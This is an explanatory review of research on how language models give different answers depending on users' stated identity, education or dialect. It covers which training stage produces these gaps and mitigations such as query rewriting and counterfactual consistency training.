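- On questions from a benchmark called Difference Awareness for which the right answer treats both groups equally, plain GRPO finished with lower accuracy than any of the alternatives they tested.
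- Three model judges gave its written answers lower marks for consistent substance, consistent tone, equal assumptions about ability, and the absence of unrequested remarks about identity.

The DiscrimEval gap also grew when Demir and colleagues added dependent requests and prompts without people to the training. But on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the trained model was more accurate and less biased than the starting model, so an auditor using only BBQ would have concluded that the training was an improvement.

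Reinforcement learning caused the change, since nothing else happened between the two measurements. It is less certain why. Demir and colleagues describe the starting model as invariant but unhelpful, and a model that writes poor answers for everybody has little to tailor. Training made the answers more helpful, which may also have given them more room to differ between users.

One result suggests that the reward was partly responsible. For each group, Demir and colleagues took the answers written for the other group, swapped the gendered or racial words, and scored them alongside the group's own answers under the same prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the two sets scored nearly the same. Afterwards, each group's own answers scored more than 0.4 points higher. The reward model therefore favoured the differences that grew, as the own-prompt bonus would predict. However, software made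 the swaps word by word, and clumsy rewrites may explain some of that gap.

The experiment does not show which group got worse answers. The judges saw one answer at a time, had to imagine how it would read for the other group, and did not check its facts. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair, although averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

These results come from one four-billion-parameter model and one reward model, and the only identities compared were black and white, and female and male. The comparisons did not cover education or command of English, which mattered most for Alexei. The identity that varies also often belongs to someone other than the user, as when a user asks which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old girl would enjoy. Demir and colleagues do not report separate results for prompts about the user, so the gaps may have grown mainly in answers about other people.

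## Locating the source by comparing training stages

Pretraining, raters and reward could each have produced the gap between Alexei's answers and the neuroscientist's. A developer who has saved the model at each stage of training can narrow this down by testing every saved version on the same counterfactual pairs. If the base model already has the same gap as the finished assistant, post-training probably didn't create it. If the gap first appears after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, that stage at least helped to produce it.

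The change over post-training is the gap between two users in the post-trained model minus the gap in the base model. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influences both models equally, such as an awkwardly worded biography, but not the effects of the many other things that post-training changes.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a base model answers only half of the test questions and follows the rest with more questions, as an exam book might. When it does answer, it is right 90% of the time for the neuroscientist and 70% of the time for Alexei. Its measured accuracy is then 45% and 35%, a gap of 10 points. If post-training teaches the model to answer every question and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 90% and 70%. The gap doubles to 20 points, even though the model's accuracy on the questions it answers hasn't changed for either user.

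Low ability can also hide a gap. On a hard test with four options, a weak base model gets about 25% right for everybody, which is no better than guessing, so its score can't fall much further for Alexei. Length affects comparisons of written answers, because a longer answer has more places where a fact could be missing or a condescending remark could appear.

Researchers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because both lowered Claude's accuracy score in the same way. Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, so a gap in refusals probably starts there, even if a gap in knowledge began earlier.

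Researchers who compare a base model with an assistant usually change the prompt as well as the weights. Developers train assistants with a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has had little or no training on these markers, so researchers often give it plain text instead.

### Holding the prompt fixed

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Rennard and Xypolopoulos varied the people a model had to simulate, not the user. The model estimated how 1,000 people of a given description, such as black Republicans, would answer questions from American opinion surveys, and the researchers compared its estimates with real responses. When a description combined two traits, the models mostly answered as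 if only one applied, and they ignored race and religion too often.

To find out where this habit came from, the researchers tested the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in three conditions. The plain prompt looked like a database of survey records. Two completed records on neutral subjects (weather forecasts and commuting) showed the format. The last record broke off where the answer should begin, so a base model could continue it without knowing how to chat. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the model kept race or religion minus how often that trait was the more influential one among real respondents.

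| Weights | Prompt | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Survey records | −10.8 | −5.3 |
| Post-trained | Survey records | −10.2 | −5.9 |
| Post-trained | Chat template | −10.2 | −6.3 |

The first two rows differ only in the model's weights, and the last two differ only in the prompt. Neither difference changed the figures by more than a point, so the neglect of race and religion seems to come from pretraining.

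A test can also find no change because it is too weak to detect one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore calculated the smallest shift that their comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the change in weights, it was 5.9 points for race and 2.7 for religion, so post-training could have removed about half of either deficit without the test reliably detecting it. They repeated the comparison of weights on Mistral 7B, where the base model's deficit for religion was 3.6 points but the smallest detectable shift was 5.3. That result is compatible with post-training having removed the deficit entirely. The result for race is more informative because the deficit, 7.3 points, was larger than the smallest detectable shift, 5.8.

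The researchers also checked that the base model responded to the traits in the prompt, and found that its answers differed more between groups than real people's did. Anyone who studies user identity this way needs the same check. If a base model ignored Alexei's biography, it would show no gap, and researchers would then blame post-training for a gap that appeared only because the model had learned to pay attention to the biography.

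### Repeating and swapping the fine-tuning

Chance can also produce a difference between two versions of a model. Fine-tuning presents its examples in a random order and may start some weights at random values, both determined by a number called the *seed*. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured how much the seed affects 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which answers shift towards a number mentioned in the question. The tests did not vary the user's identity.

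Researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two sets of example answers, Tulu 2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had originally used Tulu 2 and T5's had used Flan, so each model was also trained on the other's dataset, a swap the researchers call *cross-tuning*. They repeated each combination with three different seeds, which gave them 12 models. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a developer who fine-tunes only once could mistake a chance result for an effect of the data.

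To compare the influence of the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, one study treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, about 11% closer than models with different bases (1.33). Models fine-tuned on the same dataset were 1.24 apart, about 4% closer than models fine-tuned on different ones (1.28).

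Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, and they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But the models form only loose groups. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by dataset scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the text they learned from may not fully explain the difference. The researchers trained only a limited set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have led them to underestimate the influence of fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned only on example answers, so their results offer little evidence about the effects of raters or reward.

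Cross-tuning can show that a bias depends partly on the base model, even when a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that it came from the fine-tuning data. One of the biases concerns whether the believability of a conclusion affects how a model judges a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. Afterwards they scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 had positive ones, so the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out. A gap that first appears in Alexei's answers after fine-tuning could likewise depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

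### User expertise and reading level

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) varied how users described themselves. They used questions that people in 20 occupations might ask at work, followed by a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They compared the base and post-trained versions of two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3 model, with two to nine billion parameters.

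They measured how strongly the model's activations represented the user as an expert, and the reading level of the model's answer. For the first, they subtracted the average activations for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts, then measured how far each prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction. They based the reading level on the length of the answer's words and sentences and on how common its words were.

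Post-training generally raised the expertise score but mostly kept the groups in the same order. This suggests that the models learned in pretraining which users to represent as more expert. One exception was the larger Gemma model, whose post-trained version gave white users lower scores.

Reading level changed more. The differences between adults and children, and between college graduates and people who never attended college, grew considerably, while differences by race and gender stayed about the same. An income gap also appeared, with simpler answers for users who said they had a low income. The appendix text describes this as a gap in expertise scores, but the results for individual occupations show it in reading level too.

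Post-training therefore seems to have taught these models to make more use of information they already represented. Simpler language is appropriate for a child, and may suit some people who never went to college. It is harder to justify for someone with a low income, because income is poor evidence of what a person understands.

This comparison is the closest to Alexei's case because it varies the user's education and covers both stages, but it measures reading level rather than accuracy. It also has the same problem as the invented example above. A base model may continue a question with text that doesn't answer it, and there is little reason to expect such text to vary with the user's education, so part of the growth in the gap could come simply from the model learning to answer.

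### Job applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. The study varied the demographics of a job applicant, not of the user. Each model read a vacancy and two applicant profiles and chose one person to interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and collected 121,600 choices for each version of each model. They allowed the models to output only one of the two names, which removed differences in refusals and answer length.

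Compared with their base versions, post-trained models were 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant. Eight of the ten models moved in this direction, while Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1 moved slightly the other way. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap as a base model but a 10-point gap after post-training.

The changes for race and gender were less consistent. On average, post-training moved choices towards black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but a few models account for much of this. As base models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were about 7 points less likely to choose black applicants, and post-training removed nearly all of that gap. Without these two models, the average shift for race is close to zero. Post-training also created a gap by age in Granite 4, so it can reduce one bias in a model while adding another.

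The models also became better at choosing by qualifications, which explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. The base models evidently chose more at random, which could have hidden a preference for younger applicants. But the randomness did not hide every gap, since the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had large gaps by race.

The developers of Olmo 3, one of the ten models, also release versions from partway through post-training. Bone and colleagues compared these versions and found that the age gap grew during fine-tuning on example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing qualified applicants, so skipping it would sacrifice that improvement. They had intermediate versions only for Olmo, and they call fine-tuning the most likely source, not a proven one.

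### Quoted speakers

In the hiring study, the researchers had to take post-training as the developers had done it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained the models themselves, so they could change one step at a time. They varied the dialect of a speaker quoted in the prompt, who was neither the user nor an applicant. The prompt gave a tweet in African American English (AAE) or in standard American English, followed by "He is". The researchers then recorded the probability of various words for personality traits. For matched pairs of tweets xᵢ and yᵢ with the same meaning, the association of a trait t with AAE is the average of

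log [p(t | xᵢ in AAE) / p(t | yᵢ in standard English)].

A positive value means the model links the trait more with AAE. Because the prompt never mentions race, the researchers call this a *covert* bias.

Researchers trained Llama 3 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, using three methods. Two, DPO and ORPO, train the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The third, RLOO, is reinforcement learning with a reward model. The base model linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Mistral started with a different pattern, and preference training barely changed that either. Associations with explicit racial terms were easier to change.

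Barnhart and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on example answers before preference training makes biases more rigid. Their evidence that biases then change more uniformly is stronger than their evidence that biases stop changing. After this extra step, preference training moved the associations of different traits by more similar amounts, but the average change did not always shrink. For matched tweets, it fell from 0.175 to 0.053 for personality traits but went from −0.022 to 0.077 for occupations.

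These covert associations appear to come from pretraining. It isn't surprising that they persisted after training on HH-RLHF, because few of its comparisons are likely to depend on a speaker's dialect, so this training does little to change what the model associates with AAE. Barnhart and colleagues suspect, based on Meta's own post-trained Llama 3, that heavier training can alter such biases but also introduce new ones. A link between a dialect and a trait also doesn't show that a user who writes in that dialect would get a worse answer.

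### Names in real ChatGPT use

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to it with different names stored for the user. ChatGPT can store facts about a user between conversations, most commonly a name, and at the time of the study it had the user's name in about 15% of chats. The names tested suggested a man or a woman, and an Asian, black, Hispanic or white user. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, from writing a cover letter to debugging code.

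One request from a public dataset was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's stored name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley.

The researchers gave a language model a request and a pair of answers to it. They used the model to rate whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The prompt did not show which name had produced which answer. In an earlier version it did, and the model rated almost any difference as harmful, even after the researchers swapped the labels. They also presented each pair in both orders.

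Random variation can make a pair look stereotyped. If every user had an even chance of getting either kind of project, a quarter of pairs would still give education to a woman and engineering to a man. The score therefore subtracts the rate of reversed pairs:

h = Pr(the pair fits the stereotype) − Pr(the pair reverses it).

Suppose Ashley gets education projects 50% of the time and Anthony 5% of the time, and the rater calls every mismatched pair harmful. The first probability is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the second is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so h = 0.45, the difference between 50% and 5%. If the name had no effect, h would be zero. The overall score is the average of h over many real requests.

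Eloundou and colleagues checked these ratings against those of a diverse group of people. The two sets of ratings matched closely for gender but less well for some racial stereotypes, so the results for race are less certain. The worst stereotypes appeared in open-ended writing, such as stories. The same language model also rated the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and these ratings did not differ significantly between groups of names.

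In the study, reinforcement learning greatly reduced the bias, which is evidence that a late stage of training can make answers depend less on the user's identity. But this evidence concerns stereotypes, not the accuracy gap in Alexei's case. A first name is also a weak indicator of schooling. Outside researchers can apply the method to other data, but they cannot reproduce the results because the conversations are private.

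### Does reinforcement learning shrink gaps or widen them?

Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened most of the gaps they measured. The OpenAI result seems to contradict this, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Eloundou and colleagues | Demir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity varied | The user's, through a stored name | Often that of a person the user asks about |
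| Outcome | Harmful stereotypes | Yes-or-no decisions, consistency of advice and tone |
| Starting model | OpenAI models with stereotypes to reduce | A small model with almost no gaps |
| Reward | OpenAI's own training | One public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| Result | Much less bias | Wider gaps on most measures |

How training changes the gap may depend largely on the starting model. If the gap is already close to zero, a change of any size is likely to widen it, while a model with obvious stereotypes has much more room to improve.

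The choice of outcome measure also matters. Demir and colleagues' model improved only on BBQ, a test of stereotypes and the closest of their measures to OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning could reduce crude stereotypes while making advice differ in subtler ways. The rater in the OpenAI study had instructions to ignore minor differences, so its score would miss some of these subtler differences.

The rewards probably differed too. OpenAI had reason to penalise stereotyped answers, whereas Demir and colleagues used only Skywork's score, which slightly favoured answers written for the user's group. Even a reward that ignores names could have lowered OpenAI's score. Suppose reinforcement learning favoured the engineering reading of "ece" for everyone and divided the odds of education projects by four. The share of education projects would fall from 50% to 20% for Ashley and from 5% to about 1%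 for Anthony, so h would drop from 0.45 to 0.19. Changing the name from Anthony to Ashley would still multiply the odds of education projects by 19, as before.

The two findings therefore don't conflict. The best check would be to take both sets of measurements on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, then repeat the training with a different reward.

### Which gaps researchers have traced

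The gaps traced most clearly to a training stage do not involve the user. Llama's neglect of race and religion when simulating survey respondents goes back to pretraining, and there is weaker evidence of the same in Mistral. The covert associations both models make with African American English (AAE) also go back to pretraining. The bias against older job applicants mostly grows in post-training, probably during fine-tuning.

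The evidence on which training stage creates gaps between users is weaker. Reading-level gaps by age and education appear to grow during post-training, but this finding lacks the controls for prompt and chance that better designs provide. Reinforcement learning reduced name-based stereotypes in OpenAI's models, but that doesn't show which stage created them.

None of these comparisons tracks how accuracy for users with different levels of schooling or English changes from one training stage to the next. We therefore still don't know which stage produced Claude's lower accuracy for Alexei, its extra refusals or its condescending tone. These problems may have begun at different stages, since the refusals probably come from post-training while the wrong answers could have begun earlier.

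Researchers could run the missing test on a model like Olmo 3. They would give each version saved during training the paired Iranian biographies and the TruthfulQA questions, once as plain text and once in the chat template. Requiring the model to choose one of the options would separate wrong answers from refusals, and repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds would show how much of any change is due to chance. Only Anthropic could do this for Claude 3 Opus, because its weights are private.

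## Keeping identity out of the generator

If Alexei's biography makes his answer worse, a developer can try to keep it from influencing the *generator*, the model that writes the answer. This needs no retraining and could work no matter which stage of training produced the gap. The weakest method is to tell the model to ignore the user's identity. A stronger one is to withhold stored information about the user, and the strongest is to rewrite the question so that the generator never receives the identity cue.

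### Fairness through unawareness

The idea predates chatbots and is known as *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines it as the view that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race or gender. A bank could comply by deleting the gender column from its customer data. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) recount how Goldman Sachs used a similar defence, saying it did not base decisions on gender, after married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands.

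The remaining data can still reveal the deleted attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this problem *redundant encodings*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of clues. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warned that months or years of online activity could reveal a person's group in the same way. The same risk now applies to assistants that remember past conversations.

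Identity is harder to remove from text than from a table, because text has no gender column to delete. Even the use of "I" reveals something about a writer's status. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which language models easily guessed personal traits from Reddit profiles. They conclude that unawareness is impossible for language models, partly because the training text is full of information about people.

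Helping Alexei requires less than that. The model can know a great deal about villages and schooling, as long as his own background doesn't affect his answer. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a definition that fits this narrower goal:

M(X) = M(X without A),

where M is the model's output, X is the input, and A is the words that name a social group. Deleting those words before the model runs makes the two sides equal automatically. But the definition covers only words that name a group, so Alexei's broken English would stay in the input.

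### The personalization bias score

To compare remedies, researchers need to measure how much performance varies between users. Zhang and colleagues use a *personalization bias* score (PB). If sᵢ is the model's score for identity i, and s̄ is the average over n identities, then

PB = (|s₁ − s̄| + |s₂ − s̄| + … + |sₙ − s̄|) / n.

Suppose a model answers 82% of questions correctly for users with a PhD, 80% for college students and 75% for high school students. The average is 79%, the deviations are 3, 1 and 4 points, and PB is 8/3, or about 2.7 points. A model that answered 40% correctly for all three groups would have a PB of zero, although it would be much worse for everyone. A lower PB is therefore an improvement only if accuracy has not fallen.

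The average can also hide one badly served group. If a model is right 80% of the time for 17 identities and 62% for the eighteenth, PB is only 1.9 points. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) introduced the score as the square root of the average squared deviation. That version gives outliers more weight and comes to 4.1 points in this example, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

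### Telling the model to ignore identity

Vijjini and colleagues tested four instructions meant to reduce personalisation bias (PB) in a small Llama 3.1 model. They stated the user's identity in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and measured general knowledge and refusals of unsafe requests. The instructions lowered PB from 3.53 to between 1.84 and 2.09. The most effective one told the model that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity. But such instructions often lowered overall performance on the knowledge questions, so part of the improvement may have come from serving some users worse.

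Vijjini and colleagues also found that a model never claimed the user's trait as its own with the wording "You are a helpful assistant. I am…". When the system prompt said only "My identity is" followed by the trait, the model claimed the trait in 92% of checks. Zhang and colleagues later used the first wording to keep a model from answering as if it were the user. A developer could use it to stop Claude from answering as a villager without hiding anything about Alexei.

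Other instructions ask the model to imagine that the identity is missing. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) lists several such instructions for decisions about a person described in the prompt, rather than the user. One tells the model that using protected characteristics is illegal and asks it to decide as it would if they had been redacted from the profile. But the characteristics are still in the input, so the result depends on how well the model can disregard them.

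Zhang and colleagues used an instruction to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". Compared with no defence, it lowered PB by 73% on MMLU-Pro, but by only 11% on TruthfulQA and 10% on AmbigQA, which tests whether a model finds every reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. It also made safety behaviour less equal. PB rose by 32% in the preprint on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, and by 11% in the published paper, which uses Do-Not-Answer instead.

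### Withholding stored profiles

An assistant with memory may receive a user profile that has nothing to do with the current question. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how such profiles affect answers, using an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged historian holds an endowed chair at an elite university, while the disadvantaged one teaches part-time at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for research materials.

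The researchers put these profiles in the system prompts of 15 models and tested the models' emotional understanding. One question was what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The profile describes the user, not Kevin, so it should not change the answer. They dropped nine of the 42 questions because too many human annotators thought the answer might depend on the profile. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

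| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Accuracy changed significantly with both kinds of profile in 11 of the 15 models, and fell in all of those except gpt-oss. Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users than for disadvantaged ones, while Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

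Much of the loss may have little to do with who the user is. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points when given an advantaged user's profile, but its scores for advantaged and disadvantaged users differed by less than 3 points. In a separate test, adding an unrelated earlier conversation lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 69% to 44%, so even unrelated text can do harm. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users is better evidence that identity matters, because Fang and colleagues found that differences in the profiles' length, readability and sentiment did not explain it.

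That gap is based on only 33 questions. Each is worth 3 points, so Claude 3.7's gap of 2.7 points is less than one question per user. The researchers also compared high school dropouts with users who had a degree, and found no significant difference in the three models they tested. This is some evidence against an effect like Alexei's on emotional questions, but not much evidence about science questions.

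Leaving out the whole profile would remove any gap it causes, because both users' prompts would be the same, but it would also remove details that users want the assistant to remember, such as an allergy. Developers can instead retrieve only the parts of a profile that seem relevant. When Fang and colleagues supplied just the three sentences most similar to each question, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users narrowed from 6.7 to 3.7 points for Llama 4, but only from 4.8 to 4.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This method can still retrieve sentences that resemble a question but aren't needed to answer it. For example, a user's money worries might match a question about someone's promotion.

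Deleting only the demographic details from memory would leave other details that encode the same information. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found that the topics of earlier conversations affected salary advice more than users' demographic groups did, and those topics would remain in memory.

### Rewriting the question

Zhang and colleagues use *identity-robust generation* to remove irrelevant identity cues. In one of their examples, a user mentions being a high school student, then asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males.

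1. A small model trained to recognise particular kinds of terms looks for demographic ones. Here it should find "high school student", "Jewish" and "males".
2. A language model judges whether removing each term would change the information needed for the answer. The student's schooling makes no difference, so that term is *non-critical*. "Jewish" and "males" define what the question is about, so they are *critical*.
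3. The language model deletes the non-critical terms and leaves everything else as it was. The query becomes "What is the sign of the covenant for Jewish males?"
4. The generator answers the new query. The correct answer is circumcision.
5. If the developer wants a personalised style, a model rewrites the answer for a high school student, perhaps in shorter sentences. A final check compares its meaning with the answer from step 4. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the answer from step 4.

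In step 2, the model is instructed to keep any term it is unsure about. Requests about presentation also stay in the query, so a user who asks for bullet points still gets them.

This method would delete the sentence about Alexei's schooling and send the generator only the ovulation question. The neuroscientist's question would become identical to his, so the generator could not treat the two users differently. Any remaining difference would have to come from the optional style step or from a cue the method failed to remove.

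### How much rewriting reduces the disparity

The published paper reports that rewriting without the style step lowered PB by 77% on TruthfulQA, 89% on MMLU-Pro, 73% on AmbigQA and 45% on Do-Not-Answer. The preprint gives scores for each model and uses StrongReject as its safety test. Each table cell shows PB, in points out of 100, with no defence, with the instruction to ignore identity, and with rewriting.

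| Test | Llama 3.3 (70B) | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.15 | 1.50 / 1.55 / 0.35 | 0.86 / 0.63 / 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 4.48 / 0.61 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.20 |
| AmbigQA | 0.40 / 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.65 / 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.47 / 0.56 / 0.13 |
| StrongReject | 0.38 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 1.41 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.28 / 0.20 |

Rewriting had the lowest score in every cell. The instruction's results depended heavily on gpt-oss, which accounted for almost all of the 73% reduction on MMLU-Pro and most of the 32% increase on StrongReject.

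The average reduction from rewriting is 66.3% in the published paper, down from 77% in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues. Part of the drop comes from replacing the safety test StrongReject, where the reduction was 57%, with Do-Not-Answer, where it was 45%, but that would lower an average over four tests by only 3 points. The researchers may also have changed how they averaged, though they don't say so in either version. A simple average of the twelve reductions in the preprint's table is lower, at about 69%, because gpt-oss's large improvement on MMLU-Pro then counts for less.

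Rewriting equalised results across users with little loss in overall performance. Llama 3.3 answered 80.5% of TruthfulQA questions correctly after rewriting, compared with 80.3% when no identity had been stated. Its MMLU-Pro score was slightly lower after rewriting, at 49.1% compared with 50.1%, and its AmbigQA and Do-Not-Answer scores barely changed.

But most of the original disparities were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 97% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, and its PB fell from 0.59 to 0.11 points. On 790 questions, that is a drop from about five questions per identity to one.

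Some of the reduction may also come from removing noise rather than bias. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a few answers, even if it reveals nothing about the user. Successful rewriting makes the prompts for all 18 identities the same, which removes this variation along with any bias. Zhang and colleagues ran each test once, so their results do not show how much of the reduction came from each. They could estimate this by repeating the test with 18 irrelevant sentences, such as remarks about the weather, and comparing the scores.

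The method also worked on other wordings, including phrases from real chatbot conversations. Adding "I was born in 1985" to the TruthfulQA questions changed Llama 3.3's accuracy by 2.07 points. Rewriting cut this to 0.08, and the instruction cut it to 0.05. Rewriting also did worse than the instruction on Do-Not-Answer when Qwen3's users had several traits at once, as in "an unemployed man" (0.26 for rewriting, 0.20 for the instruction).

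In the test of the style step, the model adapted its answers for high school students and people with a PhD. PB on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA rose when the model was told to adapt its style while answering, but stayed low when it adapted a finished answer. This supports separating answering from style adaptation. But on a multiple-choice test, the model chooses its option before it adapts the style, so the score would not measure whether a simpler explanation left out useful facts.

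### Dialect and register

The method looks only for explicit demographic terms. A developer can use it to delete "I am a high school student", but not Alexei's broken English, which runs through the question itself. Zhang and colleagues leave implicit cues such as writing style to future research. The method would not remove the register effects that Van Koevering and Field found, for example, because their requests contained no sentence about identity.

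A developer could have another model rewrite every question in standard English. This might make Alexei's question indistinguishable from the neuroscientist's, but it could also change what he asked. If a user writes, "I think maybe I took two tablets," a model that treats "I think maybe" as a matter of style would delete the user's uncertainty, which a doctor would want to know about. Anthis and colleagues point out that removing implicit signs of identity may distort a text more than removing explicit ones, and that the people who wrote the text may not consent to the changes.

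Translation also moves part of the problem to the translator. If the translating model misunderstands a dialect more often than standard English, the generator will more often receive a clearly worded question that isn't what the user meant. An audit would have to compare the translated questions with what users meant, as well as the final answers.

### When the user's age matters

Even the answer to the ovulation question can depend on who is asking. If the user says she is 47, a good answer would add that cycles often become irregular in the years before menopause. If the system deletes her age, she gets the textbook answer without that information.

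The relevance check handles this kind of question badly. Its instructions define a term as critical if removing it would make the answer "entirely different", and as non-critical if the answer would be essentially the same. Neither definition fits the 47-year-old's age, because including it leaves the answer mostly the same but adds one important point. The rule to keep doubtful terms would protect her only if the model classified her age as doubtful.

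Safety questions raise a similar difficulty. Vijjini and colleagues found that telling a model the user is a minor typically made its answers safer. One of their example requests is for a dirty joke, which a model has good reason to answer differently for a child than for an adult. Removing the user's age would lower PB on this request but make the answer to the child worse.

Zhang and colleagues checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and judged all but six correct (98.8%). In one error, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about Americans' working hours, apparently because the two were on the same topic.

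But two of the researchers did the judging themselves, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, where the user's identity almost never matters, so a program that just deleted the added sentence would also have done well. A harder test would use medical, legal and benefits questions for which the right answer depends on some of the user's traits but not others. It would count how often the method deleted a trait that mattered, since that error can leave a user with worse advice than if the method had not been used.

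## Training on swapped user identities

A developer can also train the model so that an identity cue no longer changes its answers. This takes more work than rewriting the question, because the developer has to build pairs of prompts and adjust the model's parameters. But the trained model can answer Alexei's original message without a second model editing it first.

### Copying examples with the identity changed

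*Counterfactual data augmentation* is the older of two main methods. The developer copies each training example, changes the identity in the copy and keeps the target answer the same. If the data contains a good answer to the neuroscientist's ovulation question, the developer adds a copy in which Alexei asks the question and gets that answer word for word. Write x and x′ for the two prompts and y for their shared target. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

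−log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′).

Each term of the loss compares one arm with the target, not with the other arm. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, so the loss depends only on p(y | x) × p(y | x′). Suppose one model gives the target a probability of 0.9 for the neuroscientist and 0.6 for Alexei, while another gives it about 0.735 for both. Both products are 0.54, so both models have a loss of 0.62, although only the first treats the users differently.

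Augmentation can still narrow a gap, because slightly raising a low probability lowers the loss more than raising a high one by the same amount. Training therefore pushes harder to raise the target answer's probability for the user who is less likely to get it. The gap would vanish if the model gave the target with certainty to both users. But language models almost never become that certain of one long answer, and the loss doesn't depend on how they divide the remaining probability among other answers.

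Researchers first used this method against gender stereotypes. They copied text and swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the copy, so that the two versions together mentioned female engineers as often as male ones. The swapped identities belonged to people in the text, not to its readers. Kumar and colleagues later used a form of the same idea to correct reward models, adding random identity sentences to answers.

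### Penalising the difference

*Consistency training* compares the arms directly. In its general form, the loss is

task loss + λ · d(p(· | x), p(· | x′)),

where d measures how far apart the model's outputs are for the two prompts and λ sets how much that distance matters.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applied this to classifiers, which sort texts into categories. The classifier computes a score g(x) for each text, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability. The penalty is the average of |g(x) − g(x′)|, where x′ is a randomly chosen swap of x. If the probabilities for x and x′ are 0.9 and 0.6, the scores are 2.20 and 0.41, so the penalty is 1.79. The penalty is zero if both probabilities are 0.735, a case that augmentation cannot distinguish from the first.

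A classifier that gave every text the same score would also have a penalty of zero. Only the task loss, which rewards correct classifications, rules that out.

### Using the model's own answer as the target

A classifier produces one number, but a language model can write too many different answers for anyone to list them all and compare their probabilities. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, avoided this problem by taking the model's own answer to a prompt without a biasing cue, then fine-tuning the model to give that answer when the cue was present.

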